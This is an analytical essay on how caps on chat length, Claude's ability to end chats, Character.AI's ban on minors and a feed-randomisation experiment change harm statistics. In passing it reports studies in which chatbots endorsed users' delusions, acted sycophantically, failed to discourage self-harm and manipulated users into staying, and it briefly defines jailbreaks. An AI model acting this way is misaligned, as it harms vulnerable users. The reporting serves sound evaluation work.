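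Days later, Microsoft announced in a second post, also called *The new Bing & Edge*, that it had capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. Users who reached the limit had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the earlier conversation so it would not confuse the model.

Microsoft reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns, and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. The second figure doesn't show how many chats the 5-turn cap cut short, because 50 messages make 25 turns, five times the cap. It also doesn't show what share of messages came from long chats. If 99 chats have 6 messages each and one has 60, the long chat is 1% of the chats but about 9% of the messages.

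Many testers asked for longer chats. Within a week Microsoft raised the caps to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. It explained in *The new Bing and Edge* that it had imposed the first limits because of "a handful of cases". By 1 June 2023 the caps had reached 30 turns per session and 300 per day. According to Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes*, users could now continue chats that had hit the old limit.

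None of these announcements gives a rate of bad replies before or after the cap. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), which presents the cap as a remedy for "conversational drift", describes a test that did not depend on live traffic. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful, a chatbot played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results. Microsoft did not publish scores from this test.

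### The risk at each turn

The risk at turn t is the chance of an undesired reply at that turn, given that the conversation has reached it. A company estimates this risk by dividing the number of undesired replies at turn t by the number of conversations that reached that turn.

In an invented example, the risk of an undesired reply is 0.1% at each of turns 1 to 5 and 1% at each of turns 6 to 20. A hundred users each have one 20-turn chat. On average, each chat produces 5 × 0.1% + 15 × 1% = 0.155 undesired replies, so the hundred chats produce 15.5, or 0.775% of 2,000 replies. The company then introduces a five-turn cap without changing the model. The result depends on what users do when they reach the cap.

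| What users do at turn 5 | Sessions | Replies | Undesired replies | Rate per reply | Rate per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, because there is no cap | 100 | 2,000 | 15.5 | 0.775% | 15.5% |
| Stop | 100 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Start again with a clean slate, so the risk returns to that of turn 1 | 400 | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Start again and carry the context over, so the risk follows total length | 400 | 2,000 | 15.5 | 0.775% | 3.9% |

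The cap does not help users who carry the context over, but the rate per session falls by three quarters because the same 15.5 undesired replies are spread over 400 sessions. The rate per reply correctly stays the same. But it is 0.1% both when users stop and when they start again without the earlier context, even though they receive four times as many undesired replies in the second case.

A user can carry context into a new conversation by pasting in or summarising the old one, and some chatbots keep a memory of earlier chats. Bing cleared the context, so its restarted sessions probably began with less earlier context, except when users pasted the old chat back in.

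Restarting a chat can also be dangerous, because it removes warning signs along with the confusion. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes someone who expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. The company wanted ChatGPT to respond appropriately in the second chat too, and in 2026 it introduced safety notes for that purpose. Without something similar, a cap could raise the risk in the first turns of a restarted session, because a request that looks harmless there might have looked alarming in the original chat.

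### When length is the cause

If the model gets worse as a conversation grows, capping the conversation's length and starting the next one with an empty context is a real improvement. In the example, it prevents 13.5 of the 15.5 undesired replies, even though users talk just as much as before. But rising risk from turn to turn doesn't prove that length is the cause, because the conversations that reach turn 15 may have been riskier from the start.

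Suppose 90 users face a 0.1% risk at every turn and stop after 5 turns, while 10 users face a 1% risk at every turn and continue to turn 20. The average risk is 0.19% at turns 1 to 5 and 1% afterwards, so risk seems to jump fivefold at turn 6 even though no individual conversation has become riskier. If a five-turn cap leads the 10 high-risk users to start a new session each time they reach it, they still face a 1% risk at every turn, so the cap doesn't reduce their risk.

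Sessions that users restart after reaching a limit can help show whether conversation length itself raises risk. If the risk in their first turns drops to the level of other new chats, length was probably the cause. If it stays high, the cause is more likely the user, the subject or the context the user carried over.

Researchers can also vary conversation length themselves. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used chat histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, mostly while talking to GPT-4o. The researchers had newer models write the next reply at various points in excerpts of up to 20 messages, then repeated the test with more of the earlier conversation included. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm when the user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

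This test has a small selection problem of its own. An excerpt from near the start of a conversation doesn't have 350 earlier messages, so it can't be in the long version. If the short version includes such excerpts, some of the rise could come from comparing different conversations.

The extra messages may also contain bad replies for the model to imitate, so Moore and colleagues adjusted for how often earlier replies showed each behaviour. An extra 100 messages were still associated with about 4 percentage points more delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, and about 6 points more behaviour in the category that includes declaring romantic feelings for the user. They had no clear effect on sycophancy or on helping users to do harm. A cap might therefore reduce only some of these failures.

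*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) gives another reason to start afresh, based on ordinary tasks. Fifteen models performed 39% worse on average when they received their instructions over several turns instead of all at once. After a model made a mistake, it tended not to recover. These tests measured competence, not safety, but the first cause Microsoft suspected at Bing was a similar kind of confusion.

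Bing's cap therefore probably improved its replies. Microsoft had a plausible reason to blame length itself, and it cleared the context between sessions. But the size of the improvement is unknown, and the cap also prevented acceptable replies. In the example, users who stop at turn 5 avoid 15 undesired replies and lose 1,485 acceptable ones.

### Four ways to correct the comparison

The simplest correction is to compare the same turns before and after the change. In the example, if users either stop at the cap or start again with the context cleared, the risk at turns 1 to 5 is 0.1% with or without the cap, so the comparison correctly shows that the model has not improved. It can't cover turns 6 to 20, because the cap has removed them. When Microsoft raised its cap to 20 turns and then 30, those turns reappeared, and Microsoft could have compared them with the same turns from before the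 first cap.

Standardising by length works when an intervention shortens some conversations but not all, as a break reminder does. OpenAI introduced such a reminder in ChatGPT on 4 August 2025 (*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, 2025). During a long session, a pop-up asks whether this is a good time for a break, and the user can click "Keep chatting" to continue.

If a reminder after turn 5 persuades 80 of the 100 users to stop, while the other 20 continue to turn 20, the company counts 3.5 undesired replies out of 800, and its rate falls from 0.775% to 0.44%. Before the reminder, a quarter of all replies came from turns 1 to 5 and three quarters from later turns. Applying those weights to the risks after the reminder gives 0.25 × 0.1% + 0.75 × 1% = 0.775%, the same as before, so the whole fall is a composition effect and the replies themselves were no better. Users received 12 fewer undesired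 replies, which is a real benefit if the 80 who stopped did not continue elsewhere.

If the users who click "Keep chatting" are the more absorbed or distressed ones, the risk at later turns will rise after the reminder, and the standardised rate will make the model look worse than it is.

OpenAI has treated shorter use as a possible benefit, writing in the same post that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked". The reminders probably explain little of the fall OpenAI reported that October in ChatGPT's live-traffic rates. They began 11 days before OpenAI released the August model used as the baseline, so they could have contributed to the fall only if OpenAI later showed them more often or users took time to respond to them.

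A third correction links restarted sessions. The company joins sessions by the same person that are close together in time or share text, then numbers the turns from the start of the chain. In the example, 400 short sessions become 100 chains of 20 turns, and the rate per chain is 15.5% again if users carried the context over. Microsoft required users of the full new Bing to sign in, so it could have linked their sessions. The result depends on how long a gap the company allows between linked sessions, since someone who returns the next morning may be continuing the old conversation or starting a new one.

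Counting undesired replies per person per week avoids having to decide where one conversation ends and the next begins. If the chats in the example all happen in one week, the count is 0.155 per person without the cap. With the cap, it is 0.005 if users stop, 0.02 if they restart with a clean slate and 0.155 if they carry the context over. The denominator is again the original cohort, including people who have left. The same measure works for daily limits, such as Bing's 50 turns or the two hours that Character.AI allowed teenagers before it banned open-ended chat for them.

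Randomly assigning users to different caps would turn these counts into an intention-to-treat comparison, though it would still miss conversations on other services.

### When Claude ends the conversation

Anthropic lets Claude end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) gives the models' possible welfare as the main reason. In testing, the models had shown apparent distress when users persisted with harmful requests. Anthropic tells Claude not to end a chat if the user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

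The user can't send another message in the ended chat but can start a new chat immediately. They can also edit an earlier message to create a new branch, which keeps the context up to that point. A company that counts each branch as a separate conversation would count the shared beginning twice.

Anthropic gave no usage figures when it announced the feature, saying only that the vast majority of users would never notice it. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) offers a rough substitute. It gave various models a way to leave while they continued real conversations from public collections. After correcting for false alarms, it estimated that models would leave 0.06% to 7% of real conversations, depending on the model and on how it could leave. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, made the models refuse less often but leave more often. Conversations that a model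 ends may therefore be unusually likely to produce an undesired reply if they continue.

This makes Claude's endings harder to correct for than Bing's cap. Statisticians call events competing risks when one prevents another, as a death from heart disease prevents a death from cancer. A conversation can end because the user has an answer, the user gives up, the conversation reaches a cap or the model ends it. Each of these endings prevents an undesired reply at the next turn.

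A common way to estimate risk by turn is to drop conversations from the calculation when they end. This assumes that they would have had the same risk as the conversations that continued. A fixed cap doesn't bias the estimates for the turns before it, because it stops every conversation at the same point whatever its content. But Claude ends conversations because of their content, so the ones it ends may have had a different risk from the ones that continued.

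Suppose 1,000 conversations have reached turn 10. In 50 of them the user is persistently abusive, and the risk of an undesired reply at the next turn is 10%. In the other 950 it is 0.1%. If all of them continue, turn 11 will produce about 6 undesired replies, a rate of 0.6%. If the model ends 40 of the abusive conversations first, turn 11 will produce about 2 undesired replies in 960 conversations, a rate of 0.2%. The model replies exactly as before, but the lower rate at turn 11 makes it look three times safer.

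The number of undesired replies the feature prevented depends on what the users would otherwise have done. It prevented 4 if all 40 would have sent another message, but only 1 if 30 of them were about to leave. These cases look the same in the logs, which record only that the model ended the chat first.

One partial solution is to keep the ended conversations in the denominator and report the cumulative incidence, which is the share of all conversations that had an undesired reply by a given turn. This describes the original chats correctly, but it doesn't cover the new chats or branches that users start afterwards. To include those, Anthropic could have Claude mark when it would end a chat, end a random half of the marked chats, and count undesired replies to users in both groups over the following week.

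Claude is not supposed to end chats with people in immediate danger, so the feature should have little effect on the company's rates for suicide and self-harm. It could affect a rate calculated only over abusive conversations or harmful requests much more.

### How current models perform in long conversations

Recent models still do worse in conversations than in reply to single messages. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately to 98.6% of single messages showing a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but handled only 86% of longer conversations on the subject appropriately. For the older Opus 4.1 the figures were 97.2% and 56%. The single-message test alone would have made the two models look almost equally safe. The tests differ in more than length, since the longer one also checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers help without being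 overbearing.

Anthropic also had its models take over real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide and self-harm that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 replied appropriately in 91% of cases and Opus 4.1 in 36%. In a similar test of sycophancy, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, which Anthropic attributes partly to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1 describes similar tests, which use very long conversations that contain undesired replies from past models.

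A model can fail well before a conversation becomes long. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models in 4,000 three-turn conversations with users who said they intended to treat themselves. Replies were unsafe in 26.4% of conversations at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. Every conversation had three turns, so safer conversations ending early can't explain the rise. Of the conversations that began safely, 61% later included an unsafe reply. Bing's five-turn cap would not have prevented these failures, because they occurred within the first three turns.

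Some newer models do much better. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which simulated delusional users in growing distress, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not enable harm in any of the baseline conversations, while smaller open models often failed badly. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that its latest changes had improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It again did not give the starting levels. Moore and colleagues found GPT-5.4 much less prone to delusional behaviour than GPT-4o, but newer models were not better in every respect.

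Models have changed how they respond when a user refuses help, and this change is harder to judge. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The chatbot suggested such help in its first reply in 99.7% of conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped suggesting it after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash typically continued through all ten. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

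Dropping the suggestion sooner isn't necessarily worse. The Claude models rarely repeated it but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply, and Nepal and colleagues leave open how persistent a chatbot should be. Their scripted user also stayed in the conversation whatever the chatbot wrote, whereas a real user might leave after the third mention of a hotline. Live traffic would then contain fewer long conversations with the more persistent chatbots, and a comparison of their rates at later turns would cover only the users who tolerated the repetition.

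## Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Since 25 November 2025, Character.AI has barred users under 18 from open-ended chat with its characters. This removed a whole kind of conversation for that age group, whereas Microsoft and Anthropic removed only the later part of some conversations. Harmful chats with teenagers should therefore have almost vanished from Character.AI's records, whether those teenagers gave up chatbots, moved to another app or stayed on the site under a false age.

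### From lawsuits to bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people talk to more than 10 million characters written by its users, including imitations of public figures, therapists and trip planners. Several families have sued the company. As Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, one prominent case concerns a 14-year-old boy who killed himself minutes after talking to one of its chatbots. In another, two Texas families accused the company of psychologically abusing children aged 11 and 17.

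Before the ban, Character.AI had already filtered the characters available to teenagers, limited romantic conversations and added notifications about time spent. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the company had lost much of its under-18 user base because of these changes, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. A comparison that starts in October 2025 therefore excludes the teenagers who had already left.

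On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced the ban and immediately limited minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day. It planned to lower the limit in steps until the full ban took effect on 25 November. Minors could still reread old chats and make videos and stories with the characters.

*Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats* describes a model that Character.AI introduced to find minors who had not given their real age. The model estimates age partly from the kinds of characters a person chooses. Adults wrongly classified as minors can prove their age with an identity document through an outside service.

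The company settled several of the lawsuits in 2026, but on 12 October it filed for bankruptcy. It said it would close the platform if it couldn't find a suitable buyer (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). On 2 December it named a winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which plans to keep the platform running. The sale still needs court approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and the company now expects it to close around 31 December (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The original deadline was 17 December (Rijo, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, 2026).

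### A count that falls almost by definition

Suppose Character.AI counts harmful replies in open-ended chats with users it records as under 18. The ban, if enforced, would reduce that count to zero by ending those chats, even if all of those users went on chatting elsewhere and received worse replies. The rate of harmful replies would be no more informative, because it is undefined when there are no chats.

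The count misses teenagers whom the company records as adults, those who moved to other apps, and those who stopped using chatbots. In an invented example, 100 known minors each have 20 chats a month before a ban, and 5% of those chats contain a reply that breaks the company's policy for teenagers. Together they receive 100 such replies a month. The table shows what might happen after the ban, with replies judged by the same policy wherever the teenagers go.

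| What the teenagers do after the ban | Teenagers | Undesired replies before | Undesired replies after | Where the later replies appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue on the site as adults | 30 | 30 | 30 | In the company's figures for adults |
| Move to an app with a 15% rate | 20 | 20 | 60 | In another company's records |
| Stop using chatbots | 50 | 50 | 0 | Nowhere |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 90 | |

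The company's count of undesired replies to known minors falls from 100 to 0, but the teenagers receive only 10% fewer such replies overall. If the other app had a rate of 20%, they would receive 110, and the ban would have left them worse off by this measure.

The site's overall rate of undesired replies also falls, but only because the mix of users changes. If 900 adults have 20 chats a month each, with a 1% rate, they account for 180 undesired replies in 18,000 chats. With minors included, the site has 280 in 20,000, or 1.4%, so removing them lowers the overall rate to 1%.

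### Teenagers recorded as adults

A false birth date moves a teenager's chats into the adult figures, where a different policy may apply. A sexual reply that would clearly violate policy in a chat with a 15-year-old may be acceptable with an adult. Suppose the 30 teenagers who continue as adults have 600 chats, and only 6 of their 30 undesired replies also break the adult policy. The company would then count 186 undesired replies in 18,600 chats, which is still 1%. The problem would not be visible in its figures for either minors or adults.

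Teenagers recorded as adults could be at greater risk than before the ban. Character.AI had a more restricted version of its chat for known minors, which these teenagers would not get. The ban also gave teenagers a stronger reason to lie about their age, because those who told the truth now lost open-ended chat entirely.

Character.AI used to rely on users to enter their own date of birth, and Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that they could easily enter a fake one. Age limits on other chatbots don't keep all children out either. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 have used an AI chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Some of those children may have used a parent's account.

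Nobody outside the company can tell how many minors used Character.AI. Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* reports Anand's statement that less than 10% of users gave an age under 18. In a later court challenge, a group of 42 attorneys general counted more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). This share is also about a tenth, but it is a share of accounts, some of which may be long abandoned, and it too relies on recorded age.

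Other evidence suggests that minors made up a larger share of the keenest users than this. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, studied 4,172 members of Character.AI's official group on the chat service Discord and found that half were aged 13 to 17. People who join such a group are not typical of all users, so the true share of minors on the site is probably well below half, though it could easily be above a tenth.

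The age-estimation model should find some of the minors who say they are adults, but it will also flag some adults as minors. Suppose 18 million users say they are adults and 1 million of them are minors. A model that catches 80% of the minors and wrongly flags 2% of the adults would flag 800,000 minors and 340,000 adults. It would leave 200,000 minors in open-ended chat, and about three in ten of the people it flagged would be adults.

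Some of those adults may leave instead of proving their age. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) quotes one person who feared being hacked or identified and quit a chatbot platform after it asked for face verification. A fall in users after the ban may therefore include adults who left because of the age checks.

The minors who remain on the site because of the model's errors could also be an unusual group. Because the model relies partly on users' choice of characters, it is more likely to miss teenagers who choose the same characters as adults. If those characters tend to be romantic or sexual, the minors who remain could be the ones at higher risk. An audit would have to check which minors the model misses as well as how many.

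### Apps that recruited departing users

The best evidence of displacement comes from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). After the ban, the Bureau found Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives and small developers trying to attract them. It interviewed four developers and reviewed dozens of companion and roleplay sites, many of which required no real proof of age, often only a ticked box.

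Dennis Colley, who launched the companion site HereHaven in January 2026, admitted he was trying to profit from the departures from Character.AI, adding, "You'd be stupid not to, right?" He said the site's core users were roughly 16 to 25, a range that includes both teenagers covered by the ban and adults who could stay on Character.AI.

Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter, told the Bureau that users arrived from Character.AI communities "almost immediately". Luong attracted the first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. By the time of the article, OpenCharacter had 100,000 users, who spent an average of about 30 minutes a day on it. Users could connect models without safety guardrails. Most chats were romantic or sexual roleplay. Luong thought the users seemed young, but the site did not collect their ages.

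A third developer, Noé Campo, kept a list of more than 40 Reddit pages for promoting a site called Seewa AI. The site told users that their conversations were private and encrypted, but Campo could read them all. Moving to a small app can therefore expose a teenager to risks that would not show up in a count of bad replies.

These interviews make it very likely that some teenagers moved to less protected services, but the Bureau has no count of how many. Developers may exaggerate their growth, and people who agree to an interview may not be typical. The article doesn't date the arrival of Luong's early users, so they may have left Character.AI before the ban.

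The known numbers are small compared with the number of people affected. The ban covered about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users, or 2 million people, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Even if all of OpenCharacter's users were minors who had left because of the ban, they would make up only 5% of that group. Others could have gone to dozens of similar sites, large uncensored platforms or general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

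Website traffic data could help, but to show displacement it would need to track the same people from one service to another. The Bureau cites an analysis of 110 AI companion sites that estimated 46 to 91 million visits a month from the United Kingdom. This total is not enough because one person can make many visits, and the estimate has no age breakdown or comparison with the months before the ban.

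Surveys of teenagers have not settled the question either. Just before the ban, KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reported that nearly three in four teenagers had used an AI chatbot and about half used one regularly, according to polling by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children and technology. In the organisation's 2026 census, 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly.

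Those results could have occurred whether most banned teenagers moved to other chatbots or stopped using them. The two surveys may have asked different questions, and the results don't separate out Character.AI. The census surveyed 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, so its margin of error is about 3 percentage points, and wider for teenagers alone. If 2% of American teenagers had given up chatbots because of the ban, the two surveys could not have detected it.

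### Fewer users, more minutes each

Blake and colleagues, citing a Wired interview with the chief executive, report that Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in mid-2025, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on the site. Rijo reports that a sworn declaration of October 2026 gave figures of about 12 million monthly users and an average of 120 minutes a day.

The average could have risen because lighter users left, rather than because the remaining users became more absorbed. If both averages cover every monthly user, total use was 1,500 million minutes a day in 2025 (20 million × 75) and 1,440 million in 2026 (12 million × 120). Suppose nobody new joined and the 12 million who stayed had always spent 120 minutes a day. The 8 million who left would then have accounted for the other 60 million minutes, or 7.5 minutes each, and their departure alone would have raised the average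 by 60%.

If minors were a tenth of users, a ban that removed all of them would account for 2 million of the 8 million drop in users, or a quarter. The ban could explain the whole drop only if minors were 40% of users and the company removed every one. A 40% share is possible if many minors gave false ages, but there is no good evidence for it.

The rise in the average is even harder to attribute to the ban. If the 2 million minors had spent no time on the site, removing them would have raised the average only from 75 minutes a day to 83. If they had spent 150 minutes a day, removing them would have lowered the average to 67. Because many of the site's keenest users were teenagers, the ban on its own may well have lowered the average.

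Adults had other reasons to leave. Character.AI introduced advertising in mid-2025 and changed its models. 404 Media's *lobotomized character ai is showing what ai enshittification looks like* describes about 1,000 comments on one of the new models, almost all of them negative. New users may have joined, in which case more than 8 million people left.

All of this assumes that the two sets of figures measure the same thing, which they may not. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* gives 80 minutes a day for the same 20 million users. If the average started at 80 minutes, the departing users in the example would have averaged 20 minutes, not 7.5. Blake and colleagues also cite a co-founder's estimate of about two hours a day when the site had 20 million users. If that estimate used the same definition as the court declaration, the average did not rise.

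Different ways of defining the average could easily produce such differences. Someone who chats for two hours on ten days of a 30-day month averages 120 minutes per active day but 40 minutes per calendar day. Rijo also points out that the declaration doesn't specify whether the company measured its 12 million users and 120 minutes before or after it banned minors. The figures therefore can't show how many minors left, or whether the remaining users chat for longer.

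### The case for the ban, and its cost to teenagers

Some teenagers lost access to chatbots they felt had helped them. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes one who used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available, and another who "cried over it for days". Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. One poster had used an app to manage their mental health and could no longer do so because they were a minor. Others accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing emotional and creative uses.

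Losing a companion suddenly may also be dangerous. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the ban but warned in KQED's report that some children might feel as if a best friend had died. She asked the state to alert parents. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media wanted a more gradual withdrawal and more help finding clinicians. Any such harm would affect teenagers who had left the site, so Character.AI's chat data would not include it.

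Other teenagers welcomed the ban, at least in part. One wrote that "my addiction might be over finally", according to *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat*. Companion apps can make it hard for users to leave. The Bureau describes research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who studied 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps and found that the chatbot's response was emotionally manipulative in 37.4% of cases, for instance by making the user feel guilty about going. A ban could help users who want to stop but find it difficult.

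A ban can reduce harm even if some users move to worse services. If another app produces three times as many undesired replies per person, a teenager who moves there is worse off by this measure, but teenagers as a group still receive fewer of these replies as long as less than a third of them move and the rest stop. The Bureau's findings suggest that some alternatives are much riskier than Character.AI, but the share of teenagers who moved is unknown.

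The ban also protects teenagers who had not yet started using the site. A 13-year-old who would have joined in 2026 has no character to miss and may never look for a substitute. A study that followed only existing users would leave out this benefit, which could grow each year.

A company that believes its product is unsafe for children has good reason to stop offering it to them, even if a competitor will. That is a persuasive reason for Character.AI to act, but it doesn't show that teenagers as a whole became safer. Making them safer would also require regulators to deal with the smaller apps. Cristina López G, a former analyst at the research firm Graphika, doubted that banning apps one by one would end the demand, and told the Bureau that some users were teaching one another to build chatbots without safeguards.

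### Data that would decide the matter

The most useful data would come from a cohort of teenagers who used Character.AI before the announcement. Researchers would record which chatbots they used afterwards, for how long and what age they gave, and would ask about their sleep, mood and friendships. If the teenagers and their parents consented, software on the teenagers' phones could record the time spent in each app. Australia is following children in a similar way after its under-16 social media rule. Researchers would also need samples of the conversations, because time spent in an app does not show how the chatbot replied.

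Because the ban applied below a fixed age, researchers can estimate its effect with a regression discontinuity design. This compares people just below a threshold with people just above it, who should otherwise be very similar. It can separate the ban from everything else that changed that winter, which a cohort alone can't do. Someone aged 17 years and 11 months on 25 November 2025 lost open-ended chat, while someone aged 18 years and 1 month kept it. If the younger group's total chatbot use then fell well below the older group's, the ban was probably the reason.

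Researchers would usually include people somewhat older and younger than 18, fit a trend by age on each side and measure the jump at 18. They would keep 17-year-olds who got around the ban in the younger group, as in an intention-to-treat comparison. The result would apply to people near 18, and 13-year-olds might react differently. Users just under 18 would soon turn 18 and regain access, so the comparison would work only for a short period.

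This design requires true birth dates, from parents or official records. If it relies on the dates that users give the company, a 17-year-old who claims to be 18 is counted as an adult. The company could check whether accounts with a stated age just over 18 became unusually common after 29 October 2025. It could also count restricted users who changed their birth date or opened a new account on the same device.

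The bankruptcy may make such research harder. According to the company's announcement of the sale, the buyer will not receive under-18 users' accounts or the associated data. This protects the privacy of children who never expected a new owner to have their chats, but it also means that the platform's next operator may lack the records needed to trace them. The accounts of teenagers recorded as adults will probably transfer with the rest, because the company can hold back only the accounts that it knows or believes belong to minors.

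## An eight-million-user experiment that switched off a recommendation algorithm

Character.AI applied its ban to every minor at once, so no group of the same age kept open-ended chat for comparison. In 2023 an Indian social media platform stopped personalising the feeds of 2 million randomly chosen users, who could be compared with users whose feeds stayed personalised. They saw fewer hateful posts but also spent about a third less time on the platform. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, measured both effects and surveyed some of the users about what they did elsewhere.

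### Random posts for 2 million people

The platform, which Kalra calls TipTop to hide its identity, has about 200 million monthly users. It resembles TikTok and grew quickly after India banned TikTok in 2020. People scroll through a feed of images, videos and text, and often forward posts to friends on WhatsApp. An algorithm normally ranks the feed, using each user's past behaviour to predict which posts will hold their attention.

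Starting on 10 February 2023, TipTop gave 1% of its users posts drawn at random from those available in their language. Another 3%, about 6 million people, kept the normal feed. Users had agreed to such tests in the terms of service but did not know they were in this one. Kalra had registered a plan to randomise 4 million users by neighbourhood or village (*Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media*, 2023), but TipTop assigned 8 million users individually, which usually gives a more precise comparison.

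The random feeds continued until the end of the year, but the results cover only the first month and only the 231,814 people who used TipTop in Hindi and had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022. Selecting people by their earlier activity doesn't bias the comparison, because the random feed could not have affected what they did before it began.

To measure toxicity, Kalra extracted the text of about 20 million posts and scored it with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a comment is to make someone leave a discussion. Kalra checked several cut-offs against the judgments of Hindi-reading students and counted posts scoring above 0.2 as toxic. A cut-off this low catches more hateful posts but also flags more harmless ones.

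The random feed differed from the normal one in more than toxicity. Its posts had less than half as many views on average, so some users may have cut back because they found the posts dull.

### How the denominator changes the verdict

The table gives averages per user for the first month.

| | Normal feed | Random feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| All posts viewed | 246.7 | 211.2 | −14% |
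| Hours on the platform | 7.1 | 4.6 | −35% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |
| All posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
| Toxic posts shared per toxic post viewed | 0.040 | 0.047 | +18% |

The random feed reduced the average number of toxic posts each user viewed and shared. But dividing these averages by one another gives rates that change in different directions.

| | Normal feed | Random feed | Change |
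|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed per 100 posts viewed | 7.6 | 6.5 | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed per hour | 2.6 | 3.0 | +14% |
| Toxic posts shared per 100 posts viewed | 0.19 | 0.18 | −6% |
| Toxic posts shared per 100 posts shared | 2.6 | 3.2 | +23% |

If TipTop had reported toxic posts per hour, the random feed would have looked harmful. Users spent less time on each post, so their total time fell by a larger percentage than the number of toxic posts they saw. The rise per hour is uncertain, though, because the average time on the normal feed has a wide margin of error. If the true average was 6.2 hours instead of 7.1, which is within that margin, the rate per hour did not change.

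The size of a change also depends on the averaging method. The second table pools all users, so heavy users count for more. Pooling gives a 10% rise in the chance that a toxic post is shared once seen. Kalra calculates a ratio for each user and then averages the ratios, which gives an 18% rise.

The result also depends on the cut-off for toxicity. With Kalra's higher cut-off of 0.4, switching off the algorithm slightly increased the toxic share of posts viewed, from about 0.30% to 0.33%. The feed became milder overall, but the posts with the highest toxicity scores did not become a smaller part of it.

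For people who receive these posts on WhatsApp, the number sent matters more than the proportion, so the 20% fall in toxic posts shared per user is the best single measure of the benefit. The 18% rise in the proportion shared is harder to interpret. Kalra reads it as a sign that users seek out the posts they like, but the proportion counts only toxic posts that users saw. The random feed changed which posts appeared and who kept scrolling, so the proportion could have risen without anyone becoming keener to share toxic posts.

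### Less use or different behaviour?

Kalra splits the number of toxic posts shared into three factors:

toxic posts shared = (toxic share of posts viewed) × (posts shared) × (toxic share of posts shared ÷ toxic share of posts viewed)

The first factor measures exposure, the second measures use of the platform, and the third measures behaviour, meaning how readily users share toxic posts compared with other posts. In the pooled averages, exposure fell by 14%, use fell by 35% and the behaviour factor rose by 44%. Multiplying 0.86, 0.65 and 1.44 gives 0.80, the 20% fall. Without the drop in use, users would have shared more toxic posts than before.

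Kalra's accounts of this split do not fully agree. One passage of the paper describes exposure as the largest factor on average, but in a later model of user behaviour, disengagement accounts for about 55% of the effect. *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (Kalra, 2026) attributes the 27% fall in toxic posts viewed mainly to lower use by people with more interest in such posts. The published averages suggest a more even split, since users viewed 14% fewer posts and the toxic share of those posts was 14% lower.

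The model assumes that the toxic fraction of the posts a user shares is s = q^θ × p^(1−θ), where q is the toxic fraction of the feed, p is the user's own taste for toxic posts, and θ measures how much the feed influences the user. Kalra estimates θ at 0.16, so halving q would reduce s by only about 10%. In simulations for users with the strongest taste for toxic posts, changed behaviour accounts for most of the fall in toxic sharing when 60% of the feed is random, but disengagement has the larger effect at 80% or more.

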